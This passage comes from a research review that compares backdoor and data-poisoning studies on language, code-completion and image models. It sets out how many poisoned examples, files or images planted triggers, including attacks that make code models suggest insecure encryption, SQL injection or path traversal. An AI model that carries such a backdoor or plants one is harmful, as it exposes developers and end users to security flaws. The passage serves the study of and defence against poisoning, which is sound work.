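When the poison came at the end, 100 examples worked well but 20 did not. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they followed 10,000 clean fine-tuning examples than when they followed 1,000. In the Pythia pretraining runs, by contrast, three very different amounts of earlier clean text made little difference. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that harmless fine-tuning moves the weights to a state from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

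The learning rate also affects how much the order of the examples matters. When it declined steadily to a very small value, poisoned examples at the end of training had little effect because the model was hardly changing by then. Randomly placed poisoned examples still worked about as well as they did with a constant learning rate.

Clean examples that directly oppose the backdoor behaviour have a much larger effect than unrelated ones. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5 models that had learned the German backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the attack's success rate below 30%. That is roughly the number of poisoned examples, whereas nearly 100,000 ordinary English answers had barely made the attack harder. The opposing examples had the advantage of coming last, and the experiment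 doesn't show how many more poisoned examples an attacker would need if the opposing ones were mixed in from the start.

### Insecure suggestions in ordinary code

Clean data has more opportunity to counteract the poison in code-completion models. The attacker wants the model to suggest code with a security flaw but cannot add an odd phrase to the programmer's file, so the trigger is usually an ordinary context that is followed by secure code in clean files.

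Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, attacked two code-completion models, both trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories (collections of project files) from GitHub. One used the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model with over 100 million parameters. The other, Pythia, was an older kind of neural network and is unrelated to the language models of the same name.

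The attacks promoted three insecure choices: a weak encryption mode called ECB, an outdated version of the SSL protocol for secure connections, and too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key. For each choice, the researchers added 800 files that contained it. For the encryption and SSL attacks, they also added 800 files that used the same code library correctly in other ways, so that the model wouldn't suggest the insecure option everywhere. They put all the poison for a model into a single training run.

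The table shows how often the insecure option was the model's top suggestion, before and after poisoning. Pythia could not make the password suggestion because it predicts only certain parts of a program.

| Insecure option | GPT-2 model | Pythia code model |
|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 0.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Outdated SSL version | 2.2% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 39.5% |
| Too few password rounds | 0.6% → 77.4% | not applicable |

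In several cases, the rate rose from under 3% to over 40%. The attack in the first row failed only partly, since the rate at which ECB appeared among Pythia's top five suggestions rose from 72.8% to 91.8%. Still, the same 800 files could make an option the top suggestion every time in one model and never in the other.

The 800 poisoned files, about 180,000 lines in total, were a small share of the data but probably a large share of the relevant code. According to Schuster and colleagues, only about 1.5% of the repositories had that many lines, and those repositories contained 42% of all the lines. The dataset must therefore have had at least about 18 million lines, so the poisoned files were at most roughly 1% of it.

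By contrast, only about 2% of the repositories (56) contained code that chose a mode for AES, a common encryption standard. The poisoned files outnumbered the clean files that chose a mode, unless those repositories averaged more than 14 such files each. This scarcity of clean examples resembles concept sparsity in image datasets.

Making the attack more selective took more poisoned files, because the model also had to learn when to keep the secure suggestion. In another set of experiments, Schuster and colleagues tried to make the GPT-2 model suggest the insecure option only in files from one chosen project. Each attack used 3,000 files with the insecure option and 3,000 with a secure one. The insecure option became the top suggestion in 38% to 50% of the intended files, but also in 22% to 25% of other files.

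These experiments show that the attack works, but each used a fixed number of poisoned files in one dataset, so they don't measure how the attack's success changes with the number of poisoned files or the size of the dataset.

### The same poisoned files in a larger dataset

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, held the number of poisoned files fixed while adding clean code. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open code models, on 80,000 Python files, 160 of which (0.2%) were poisoned. They then used the same 160 poisoned files in a set of 160,000.

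The researchers tested three versions of the attack against four kinds of security flaw. Two versions put all of the insecure code in the poisoned files. The third, TrojanPuzzle, left out a word that the model then had to copy from elsewhere in the programmer's file. For each flaw, the researchers sampled the model's completions of 40 unfinished files. The table gives the share of files for which at least one of ten completions contained the intended flaw, averaged over the four flaws and over measurements after one, two and three fine-tuning passes.

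| Attack | 160 poisoned files in 80,000 | 160 poisoned files in 160,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (whole insecure code) | 41.88% | 36.25% |
| Covert (whole insecure code) | 41.25% | 34.79% |
| TrojanPuzzle (one part missing) | 20.42% | 20.00% |

Doubling the clean data made little difference. The largest drop in success rate was about 6.5 percentage points, and random variation in fine-tuning could account for much of it. In the diffusion experiments by Wang and colleagues, doubling the clean images cut the success rate by more than a third.

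Aghakhani and colleagues tested sets of up to 240,000 files for path traversal, a flaw that lets attackers get files from outside a web program's intended folder. With the largest set, the best success rates with ten completions were 77.5%, 80% and 55% for the three attacks, compared with 80%, 80% and 55% with the smallest. They find this unsurprising because large language models are known to memorize rare training examples.

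The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the model made the same number of passes over each dataset and so saw the poison the same number of times. With batches of 96 files, a poisoned file appeared on average about once every five batches in the smallest dataset and once every 16 in the largest. Making the poison three times sparser did not visibly weaken the attack.

But the experiment tested only one poison count. As with Carlini and Terzis's 300 poisoned images, the attack could still require a constant poisoning rate if the experiment used more poison than the attack needed in the smallest set. A success rate below 100% doesn't rule this out, because success can level off well below that, as Llama's did at about 86% in the equation fitted by Souly and colleagues.

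### How much clean code opposed the attack

The amount of competing clean code differed widely among the four flaws. To prepare the attacks, Aghakhani and colleagues searched about 246,000 files for the relevant programming context, in most cases a call to the secure function. The clean training files came from a separate collection of similar size, so the search gives an estimate of how many relevant files each training set contained.

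| Flaw | Relevant files found in about 246,000 | Expected in 80,000 | Expected in 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1,345 | 437 | 875 |
| Unsafe loading of data | 862 | 280 | 561 |
| SQL injection | 249 | 81 | 162 |
| Path traversal | 88 | 29 | 57 |

For path traversal, the 160 poisoned files greatly outnumbered the relevant clean ones, since even the set of 240,000 would have had only about 86 of those. The longest test of a fixed count therefore used the flaw with the fewest competing clean files.

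Clean code may even have helped that attack. The insecure function appears 504 times in the full collection, while only about 220 files seem to contain the secure one, judging from the figure of 88. Not all of those 504 uses are comparable, but the model had clearly seen the insecure function before. Without any poisoning, it produced this flaw in 12.5% of the test files when allowed ten completions.

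Cross-site scripting, in which a web page can run code supplied by an outsider, was the hardest flaw to plant. It also had the most competing clean files, about 440 compared with 160 poisoned ones. Aghakhani and colleagues give another reason. The insecure code occurs only seven times in the entire collection, so the model had more to learn. Competition alone doesn't explain the results. Unsafe data loading was one of the two flaws for which the attacks worked best, yet it had about two-thirds as many competing files as cross-site scripting and more than three times as many as SQL injection. Its insecure code occurred 87 times.

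The effect of competition from clean code is hard to isolate because much of that code was never in the fine-tuning set. CodeGen had already trained on a large collection of public code in six programming languages, including Python, and that training was the same whether the researchers fine-tuned it on 80,000 or 240,000 files. If the earlier training provides most of the resistance to the attack, the number of poisoned files needed would look constant as the fine-tuning set grew. The same number of poisoned files might fail in a model trained from scratch on far more clean code. Diffusion-model experiments have a similar problem, since a rule based only on the new clean images fails in continued training.

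### Rare triggers and ordinary ones

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same setup with several kinds of trigger. They fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model on 80,000 files, 160 of which came from the attacker. In the main experiments, 140 of those contained the trigger and the insecure code, and the other 20 were unaltered files with the secure code. The poison rate is therefore 0.2% counting all the attacker's files, or 0.175% counting only the 140 with insecure code.

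The triggers were a fixed comment, an unusual import (a line that loads a code library) and a common import from Flask, a tool for building web applications. In a later experiment with 160 harmful files, the researchers used no added trigger, only the programming context, as Aghakhani and colleagues had done. The table gives the results for one version of the insecure code, averaged over one, two and three passes.

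| Trigger | Completions per test file | Files with at least one insecure completion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comment | 10 | 55.0% |
| Unusual import | 10 | 47.5% |
| Common Flask import | 10 | 53.3% |
| Programming context alone | 50 | 39.2% |

The attack without an added trigger succeeded less often, even though it used more harmful files and had five times as many chances on each test file. This would be expected if clean files with the same context counteract the poison. Yan and colleagues found 536 such files in a collection of about 432,000, so a random set of 80,000 would contain about 99. Those files probably don't include the fixed comment.

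The common import may not contradict this, because its position could have made it nearly as distinctive as an invented phrase. Programmers who use Flask write the line all the time, but they normally put imports at the top of the file, whereas Yan and colleagues put it at the start of a function.

The diversity of the poisoned files may also explain part of the difference, since the main experiments built them from 20 original files and the later one from only 10. In the command-running agents that Hu and colleagues trained, a common type of file path worked much better as a trigger than a rare string, so ordinary triggers aren't always weaker. A trigger's effectiveness seems to depend on whether the model learns a different response to it from clean data, and on how easily the model recognizes it.

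Models trained on code triggers produced insecure code without the trigger more often than the model trained on the comment. In tests without the trigger, the comment model produced insecure code for 1 of the 40 files after the first pass and for none later. The model trained on the unusual import did so for 13, 9 and 7 files after one, two and three passes, and the model trained on the Flask import for 16, 7 and 5. The amount of poisoned data that makes a model respond to a trigger may therefore not be enough to make it respond only to that trigger.

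### Copies, long completions and repeated attempts

Aghakhani and colleagues produced their 160 poisoned files by making 16 versions of each of only 10 files. In the two attacks that showed the model the whole insecure code, the versions were exact copies, so the dose could be described as 160 files or as 10 files that the model saw 16 times in every pass. Yan and colleagues made seven copies of each of 20 files.

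Whether the poison is counted as 160 files or 10 originals matters because developers often remove duplicates. Both teams removed them from their clean code but added the copied poison afterwards. If a developer removed exact duplicates from the finished dataset, 160 poisoned files could become 10. But 160 different files might work better than the copies did, and Aghakhani and colleagues say a real attacker might gain from using more originals. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document had its own random gibberish, so their count of 250 doesn't have this ambiguity.

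The length of the insecure code also affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Schuster and colleagues mostly needed the model to choose one name from a short list, such as one encryption mode instead of another. The later attacks required a whole function call or several lines. If a model chose each token correctly 95% of the time, it would get a sequence of 20 tokens right in only about 36% of attempts. The number of poisoned examples that works for a one-word suggestion may therefore be too small for a longer one.

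Yan and colleagues compared three versions of the same insecure code, all with the fixed comment as the trigger. After one pass, the longest version produced 118 working insecure completions out of 400, compared with 178 and 185 for the others. A larger share of its insecure completions was also broken, 15.4% compared with about 2% to 3%. The researchers attribute part of this to their limit of 128 tokens per completion, which sometimes cut the code off.

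Success rates also depend on how many completions the researchers sample. If each completion independently contained the flaw with probability p, the chance of at least one in k completions would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each completion were an independent attempt, an attack that works in 5% of completions would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Real success rates rise more slowly. In the 80,000-file runs by Aghakhani and colleagues, the simplest attack succeeded on 41.88% of test files with ten completions per file and 56.88% with fifty. If every test file had been equally vulnerable, the second figure would have been about 93%.

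So the attack worked repeatedly on some files and hardly ever on others. Yan and colleagues' results show the same pattern for the simple attack with the fixed comment. After one pass, 154 of the 400 completions contained the flaw, but they were concentrated in 22 of the 40 test files. For the remaining files, drawing more completions would probably help less than adding poisoned files that resemble them.

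These measures make the code studies hard to compare with the chat experiments. Souly and colleagues judged individual responses, while an attack on a code model can count as a success even if only one of ten suggestions is insecure. Schuster and colleagues reported how often the insecure option came first or among the top five suggestions, along with the model's confidence in it. A programmer who sees a single suggestion faces a lower risk than the rates for ten or fifty completions imply.

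### More passes and larger models

Training longer on the poisoned code generally weakened the attack. In the 80,000-file runs by Aghakhani and colleagues, the simplest version of the attack had an average success rate with ten completions of 36.88% after the third pass, compared with 41.88% across all three passes. When they extended the path traversal runs to ten passes, success fell by 27.5 to 35 percentage points from its level after two passes.

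The number of exposures rose fivefold between those two measurements, so exposures alone are a poor guide to the dose. The result surprised the researchers because earlier work on image classifiers had shown the reverse. The model may have gradually memorized the ten original files instead of learning a pattern it could apply elsewhere. If so, more varied poison might hold up better over many passes, but the researchers didn't test this.

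The larger CodeGen model was also slightly less vulnerable on average. The three attacks succeeded 35.42%, 34.58% and 18.54% of the time against the model with 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 41.88%, 41.25% and 20.42% against the one with 350 million. By contrast, larger models tended to be easier to poison among the image-text models of Carlini and Terzis and the agents of Hu and colleagues.

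The results after the first pass differ from the averages. TrojanPuzzle then succeeded on 26.88% of test files with the larger model and 18.13% with the smaller one. The larger model may have learned the missing-word pattern faster and then lost it with further training. The experiment tested only two model sizes, both at the same learning rate, so it can't establish a general effect of model size on the number of poisoned examples needed to attack code models.

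### Removing the backdoor with clean code

Further training on clean code can weaken these attacks, but how much depends on the procedure. Schuster and colleagues and Aghakhani and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which deletes the units that are least active on clean data and then retrains the model on clean examples. In the GPT-2 model, fine-pruning cut the rate at which the insecure encryption mode was the top suggestion from 100% to zero, and lowered general accuracy by about two percentage points.

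Deleting units and retraining the model was much less effective on CodeGen. Aghakhani and colleagues deleted 4% of the units they considered and retrained the model on 10,000 clean files. After ten passes, the path traversal attacks still succeeded on 55%, 52.5% and 25% of the test files, down from 80%, 77.5% and 55%. Schuster and colleagues had deleted 80% of the units in the final layer, so the difference in results may be due to the procedure as much as the models.

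A few poisoned files in the retraining data slowed the removal of an existing backdoor. When Aghakhani and colleagues included ten among the 10,000 retraining files, far fewer than the 160 used to plant the backdoor, the three attacks succeeded on 80%, 80% and 55% of the test files after three passes. When all the retraining files were clean, the rates were 70%, 72.5% and 37.5%. After ten passes, the success rates of the two attacks that had shown the model the whole insecure code were still 10 and 15 points higher with the poisoned files than without them, while TrojanPuzzle's had fallen to 25% in both cases.

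## How many ordinary images teach a model a concept

Most poisoning experiments on image models use far smaller datasets than the billions of captioned images used to train a large image generator. Researchers can study these larger datasets without training a new model, by counting how often a concept occurs in the data and measuring what an existing model learned about it. These studies don't add poisoned images, so they can't measure a poison dose directly. They are most relevant to attacks that almost no clean images contradict, such as an attack on a new product's name. If ordinary learning takes a fixed number of images, such an attack probably does too.

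### Counting faces and painting styles

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many images of a person or an artist's work a diffusion model must train on before it can imitate them. They call this number the imitation threshold. They studied celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists, with 400 names in each group. The celebrities ranged from people with no images in the training data to one with about 360,000.

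To count the images, the researchers searched the training captions for each name. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a name showed the person or style, so they used a recognition model to compare each image with up to ten hand-checked reference pictures. For the most common names, they checked 100,000 images and scaled up the result.

They then generated 1,000 images for each name, using five prompts such as "a painting in the style of X", and measured how closely these resembled the most similar training images of the same person or artist. For faces, this imitation score was close to 0 for people with few images and reached about 0.5 for some of those with the most. They sorted the names by image count, used an algorithm to find where the average score changed, and took the first change as the threshold.

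The table gives the average threshold, in images, across 1,000 repetitions with random subsets of the names. LDM is an early latent diffusion model, and SD stands for Stable Diffusion.

| Model | Training pairs | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| SD 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| SD 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
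| SD 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

Human judgements broadly agreed with these thresholds. Fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of whom had more images than the threshold, and their ratings matched the threshold's predictions 82.5% of the time. An art expert's ratings of 20 styles matched the predictions 95% of the time.

The exact numbers depend on the method. An earlier version of *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) put the threshold for classical artists in SD 1.1 at 112 images, and the final version raised it to 304 for the same model and training data. Between versions, the researchers changed how they calculated the imitation score and began averaging over subsets of names. Either change could have moved the threshold.

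### Reading the counts as cause and effect

Famous people differ from obscure ones in more ways than the number of photographs of them. The ideal experiment would train many models from scratch, each on a different number of images of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $10 million for a concept with 100,000 images.

Instead, they compare different people within one model. They use a politician with 300 images to estimate what the model would have learned about another politician from 300 images. This works only if the images of different people in a group are equally easy to learn from, nothing else distorts the relation between image count and score, and every image of a person contributes equally.

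The researchers tested all three assumptions, but two of the tests are weak. They checked whether people are interchangeable by comparing names whose image counts differed by less than ten, and found average score differences below 0.01. Positive and negative differences cancel out, so this average could be close to zero even if individual scores varied widely.

To check that images contribute equally, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 20 random selections of 400 images and found that the scores varied little. But random selections that large contain a similar mix of good and poor images, so the result is weak evidence about any single image. Other evidence in the study suggests that images are not equally useful. Politicians had about twice as many pictures showing them alone as celebrities did, which the researchers think explains the politicians' lower thresholds. One celebrity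 had a low imitation score despite having 706 images, and she was alone in only six of them.

The test for distorting factors is more informative because the researchers set the image counts themselves. They chose ten politicians who became well known only after SD 1.4 was released, and fine-tuned that model on 50 to 800 images of them, mixed with 10,000 random images. The average imitation score was 0.07 with 50 images, 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250, 0.29 with 400 and 0.34 with 800.

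In the original SD 1.4, the threshold was 234 images, and the politicians above it also had an average score of 0.26. Verma and colleagues conclude that their method finds nearly the right number. The match is less exact than it looks, because the average includes politicians with far more than 234 images, and someone just above the threshold would presumably score lower.

### A gradual curve

The fine-tuned model's scores rise by about 0.07 each time the number of images doubles, with no sharp jump at 250 images. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of images accounts for about 98% of the variation. Verma and colleagues report a large jump in the pretrained models' scores. However, an algorithm that looks for changes in the average can find a change even when scores rise steadily, so the threshold may be only a convenient reference point in a gradual increase.

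In a much broader study, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of curve when they examined 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests appeared in five training sets, the largest with 400 million image-text pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the concept and an image-tagging program found it in the picture.

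In both kinds of model, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

S = a + b ln m

Here S is the average score on a concept, m is the number of matching pairs in the training set, and a and b are constants. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 improves the score as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. For CLIP, the relation held for classifying images and for matching them with captions. For the text-to-image models, the main results use a score for how attractive a picture looks, which is a poor measure of whether the model knows the concept. But scores for how well the picture matched the prompt showed a similar trend.

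The curve doesn't rule out a sharp threshold for each concept, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged the scores of concepts with similar counts. If the thresholds fell at different counts, the average would still rise gradually. The fine-tuning scores for the ten politicians are also averages.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training set is more likely to contain near-copies of the test images. They took a set of 200 million training images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. Models trained on the rest performed much worse overall, but the log-linear relation remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic image-text pairs. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP only on object combinations absent from its training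 data, and the separate frequencies of the objects still predicted how well it did.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on this test than on ImageNet, although the gap seemed to narrow for larger models. Carlini and Terzis found that larger CLIP models were also easier to backdoor. Both results suggest that larger models learn more from a few examples.

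### The same number of images in a larger dataset

To test for a constant count, researchers would have to compare concepts that occur equally often in training sets of different sizes. Neither study was designed to do this. Suppose that the score also depends on the size of the dataset, D:

S = a + b ln m − d ln D

The number of images needed for a given score then has an elasticity of d/b with respect to dataset size, D. If d is 0, the number needed is the same at any dataset size, and if d equals b, only the concept's share of the dataset matters. But D is the same for every concept in a single dataset, so both cases produce the same straight line and can't be told apart there, even with thousands of concepts.

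Udandarao and colleagues studied CLIP models trained on 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, so in principle one could compare equally common concepts across them. But CLIP also learns more about images in general from a larger dataset, which could raise its accuracy on every concept and hide any effect of dilution.

Their counts do help show whether competing clean data grow with the dataset. Concept frequencies in the four CLIP training sets were strongly correlated (coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97), although the sets differ greatly in size and in how their creators selected the images. This suggests that a subject common in a small collection will usually be common in a large one, though its exact share may differ. Applying the 2% rule from *Nightshade* to whole datasets relies on much the same assumption.

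The thresholds found by Verma and colleagues come closer to testing whether the required count is constant, because their models trained on sets of three sizes, the largest with almost 15 times as many pairs as the smallest. The celebrity threshold was 626 images on the smallest set and 617 on the largest. It would have risen to about 9,200 if imitation required a constant share of the data. The other three thresholds also fell. The elasticities over this range are between about −0.13 and 0.

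However, the models differ in more than their training data. The thresholds fell between LDM and SD 1.5, then rose in SD 2.1, with elasticities of about 0.1 to 0.55 over that last step. Dataset size alone can't easily explain both changes. Verma and colleagues suspect that SD 2.1's different text encoder raised its thresholds. The results are still good evidence against a constant share, because differences between the models would have had to offset a nearly fifteenfold increase. But the results can't distinguish an elasticity of 0 from a moderate positive one.

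In the fine-tuning test, 250 images made up about 2% of the data, while 234 images are only about 0.00001% of the 2.3 billion pairs used in pretraining. Similar numbers of images therefore had a similar effect even though their shares of the data differed by a factor of roughly 200,000. But the fine-tuned model had already learned what faces look like and was trained on the new images last, as in the poisoning experiments that continue training a finished model, so the comparison can't show how many images a model trained from scratch on a small dataset would need.

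*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) reports a related result for how language models represent facts, such as which city is a country's capital. The quality of these representations was closely related to how often the fact's two terms occurred together in the training text. A formula fitted to such measurements could also estimate, with low error, how often terms occurred in the training data of a different model. We would expect the formula to transfer between datasets if absolute counts matter, but the transfer is strong evidence only if the datasets differ greatly in size.

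### Ordinary images and poisoned ones

How many ordinary images a model needs depends partly on how well their captions describe them. Udandarao and colleagues found that the caption and picture had no concept in common in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M, 17% in Conceptual Captions and 36% in YFCC. This supports Yao and colleagues' suggestion that YFCC is noisier. An attacker writes the captions for the poisoned images, so none has to be wasted in this way.

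Counting by caption also misses many pictures. Verma and colleagues ran face recognition on 100,000 random images and found 120 matches for ten very famous people, but only six of those images had captions naming the person. They consider the omission negligible because the other 114 are a tiny share of the 100,000 images, although they are 95% of the matches. The effect on the thresholds may still be small, since a picture without a name in its caption does little to teach the model whose face it shows.

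Repetition makes the counts harder to interpret. *i1* (2026), which presents an open text-to-image model, reports that performance fell only slightly when the number of distinct training images was cut from about 88 million to 4.4 million, with the total amount of training unchanged. The model saw each remaining image about 58 times. If the same is true of a single concept, a small number of images repeated many times could teach it nearly as well as a much larger number seen once. An imitation threshold measured in images would then depend on how many passes the model made over its data.

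Poisoned images can also be more effective than ordinary ones, as the optimized images in *Nightshade* were. The imitation threshold is therefore not the minimum number of images an attacker needs, even when there is no competing clean data.

The log-linear curve suggests why the number of poisoned images needed to change a familiar concept might grow with the number of clean ones. Adding Δ images to the m already in the training set raises the score by b ln(1 + Δ/m), so for a given change, Δ must be a fixed proportion of m. Shan and colleagues found the same proportional relation when they measured how much poison it took to overturn a concept. This is only an analogy, because the curve describes clean images that reinforce a concept rather than poisoned ones that contradict it.

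## The studies compared on one scale

Three images, 160 code files and 250 documents are hard to compare directly, because the training sets were of very different sizes and the models trained on the poisoned examples a different number of times. The table compares the main results. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published numbers, and a dash means the results discussed so far don't yield one.

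| Study and model | Attack | Poison count | Training set | Poison rate | Exposures | Competing clean data | Clean data varied at a fixed count? | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: language models, from scratch | gibberish after a rare phrase | 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 0.007%* to 0.00016% | 250* | near zero | yes | −0.24 to 0.24* |
| Souly and colleagues: Llama, fine-tuning | harmful answers after a rare phrase | 30 to 34* | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 3% to 0.03%* | 30 to 34* | one refusal per poisoned example | yes | 0.02* |
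| Souly and colleagues: GPT-3.5, fine-tuning | German after a rare phrase | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 5–9% to 0.05–0.09%* | 50 to 90* | near zero | yes | −0.13 to 0.13* |
| Carlini and Terzis: CLIP, from scratch | false label after a patch | 300; 75 weakens above 1 million pairs | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | 0.6% to 0.01% for 300 | 9,000* for 300; 2,250* for 75 | near zero | yes | just above 0 to 1 or more* |
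| Carlini and Terzis: CLIP, from scratch | false label for one photograph | 3 | 3 million pairs | 0.0001% | 90* | similar photographs, number unknown | no | — |
| Shan and colleagues: diffusion, from scratch | wrong subject for an ordinary word | about 100, optimized | 1 million images | 0.01%* | — | 2,260 images on average | no, but they measured the count needed as related clean images increased | about 1* if the concept's share is stable |
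| Shan and colleagues: diffusion, continued training | wrong subject for an ordinary word | about 100, optimized | 100,000 new images | 0.1%* of the new images | — | about 100* new and 986,000 earlier images | no | — |
| Wang and colleagues: diffusion, fine-tuning | a copyrighted picture after ordinary phrases | 118 | 5,000 to 60,000 clean images | 2.34% to 0.20% | — | similar phrases, number unknown | yes | about 0.9* |
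| Aghakhani and colleagues: code model, fine-tuning | insecure code in an ordinary context | 160 | 80,000 to 160,000 files | 0.2% to 0.1% | 480* | 29 to 437 files in the smaller set* | yes | — |

The elasticity is the easiest column to compare. It depends only on how many times larger the number of poisoned examples and the dataset become, so it doesn't matter whether a study counts documents, images or files.

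The elasticities close to 0 all come from language models triggered by rare phrases, and those close to 1 all come from diffusion models triggered by ordinary words. No experiment in the table measures the elasticity for a diffusion model with a rare trigger, or for a language or code model with an ordinary one. The pattern could therefore be due to the kind of model, the rarity of the trigger, or both.

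### Counting exposures

Multiplying each count by the number of training passes gives the number of exposures, which changes the order of the studies. The language models trained once on each of the 250 documents, for 250 exposures. CLIP made 30 passes over the 300 patched images, for 9,000 exposures, or 36 times as many. There were fewer code files than documents, but three passes over the 160 files make 480 exposures. The three copies of one photograph become 90 exposures, about the same as the upper end of the range for GPT-3.5.

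More exposures don't always make an attack stronger. With 240,000 code files, two of the three attacks on path traversal reached their highest success rate after a single pass, or 160 exposures to the poison. In the CLIP studies, Bansal and colleagues' attack worked 95.3% of the time after 4,800 exposures (75 patched images over 64 passes), while Carlini and Terzis's worked about 50% of the time after 9,000.

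Repeating the data doesn't affect the elasticity if the number of passes is the same at every dataset size, because repetition then multiplies both counts by the same factor. If Wang and colleagues made fewer passes over their larger datasets, the 0.9 calculated from their diffusion experiments is too high.

### Three rules for the dose

Three simple rules could describe how many poisoned examples an attacker needs:

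- **constant count:** N = N₀, whatever the size of the dataset
- **constant rate:** N = ρD, where ρ is a fixed share of the dataset
- **competition:** N = N₀ + rC, where N₀ is the number needed without any competing clean data and r is the number of extra poisons needed for each competing clean example

None of the experimental studies proposes the competition rule. It is an interpretation of their combined results. If competing examples make up a stable share of the data, C grows in proportion to D, and the rule gives an elasticity of

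rC / (N₀ + rC)

The elasticity is 0 when nothing competes with the poison and approaches 1 when competing examples are plentiful. If N₀ is 50 and r is 0.02, the elasticity is 0.04 with 100 competing examples, 0.5 with 2,500, and 0.99 with 250,000. The same attack could therefore seem to need a constant number of poisoned examples in a small dataset and a constant poisoning rate in a very large one.

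| Result | Constant count | Constant rate | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents work across a 43-fold range of data | fits | fails | fits |
| Fine-tuned chat models need similar counts across a 100-fold range | fits | fails | fits |
| 300 patched images work across a 60-fold range | fits | possible | fits |
| 75 patched images weaken above a million pairs | poor fit | fits | poor fit |
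| 3 copies of a photograph in 3 million work better than 15 in 15 million | poor fit | poor fit | poor fit |
| The count needed rises with the clean images of a concept | fails | fits if the concept's share is stable | fits |
| Rarer concepts in the same dataset are easier to poison | fails | fails | fits |
| About 100 optimized images work in new data after long pretraining | fits | fails | fails if old images count fully |
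| 118 images lose strength as the clean images increase | fails | nearly fits | fits if C is large |
| 160 code files work about as well when the data double | fits | possible | possible |
| Clean number lists strengthen a backdoor | fails | fails | fails |

The results for rare phrases rule out a constant rate but can't distinguish between the other two rules, which are identical when C is zero. The Llama experiment doesn't distinguish between them either, even if its refusals count as competing data. It always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, so C equals N and the competition rule becomes N = N₀/(1 − r), which is also constant.

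The most informative comparison is between concepts in the same dataset. Shan and colleagues used mislabelled images to poison 15 kinds of object that differed in how often they appeared in the training data, and the attack worked better on the rarer ones. A constant count or rate of poisoned examples would not explain this, because neither depends on which word the attacker chose. Success also followed semantic frequency more closely than word frequency, as expected if pictures of puppies make the word "dog" harder to poison.

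The weaker effect of the 75 patched images is harder to explain by competition than by a constant rate, because no clean picture contradicts the patch.

But the weaker attack doesn't necessarily mean that many more poisoned images were needed, because 75 may have been barely enough for the smaller dataset. If the attack needed 72 images in a million pairs and had an elasticity of 0.1, it would need 77 in 2 million, so 75 would be too few. Clean data might also counteract the poison indirectly. A patched photograph of a dog still contains a dog, and the more firmly clean pictures teach the model to match dogs with captions about dogs, the more the patch has to override. Carlini and Terzis didn't test this explanation. If it were right, one would also expect a similar effect for rare phrases in text, but the counts there stayed flat.

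For continued training, the competition rule needs separate values of r for old and new clean images. Even if the 986,000 earlier images per concept provided all the resistance to 100 optimized images, each earlier image would offset only about 0.0001 poisons. When the model trained from scratch, each clean image offset about 0.02, roughly 200 times as much. The value of r may also fall the longer the model trains after last seeing a clean example.

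For code, the competition rule predicts that the number of poisoned files needed will grow with the training set when the trigger is an ordinary context, but nobody has measured r, so the size of the increase is unknown. Doubling the training set from 80,000 to 160,000 files added about 438 files that competed with the cross-site scripting attack and 28 that competed with path traversal. If r were 0.02, as it is for optimized images, the attacker would need about nine more files for cross-site scripting and fewer than one for path traversal. But the poisoned code was not optimized in that way, so the r of 0.44 for plain mislabelled images may be a better guide. At that value, the attacker would need 193 more files for cross-site scripting and 12 for path traversal.

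An average over several flaws could hide such a difference. The simplest attack's average fell from 41.88% to 36.25%, which could mean a small drop for all four flaws or a drop of about 22 percentage points for one. A direct test would measure the fewest poisoned examples that work for a single, common context at several dataset sizes. It would preferably use models trained from scratch, so that all the competing code is in the data that the researchers vary.

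In the number-list experiments by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean data made the backdoor stronger, which contradicts all three rules. N₀ evidently varies for a given model, depending on whether the other data help the model identify the trigger. Hu and colleagues' results with agents suggest that it also depends on how hard the planted behaviour is to learn.

### What theory predicts

Most of the theoretical work points towards a constant rate, but under conditions that differ from those of the large experiments. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, set out to explain the near-constant count in language models. They analyse a much simpler case, with two classes of data points scattered around two centres. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α and gives them the label of the other class. The model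 is a single artificial neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

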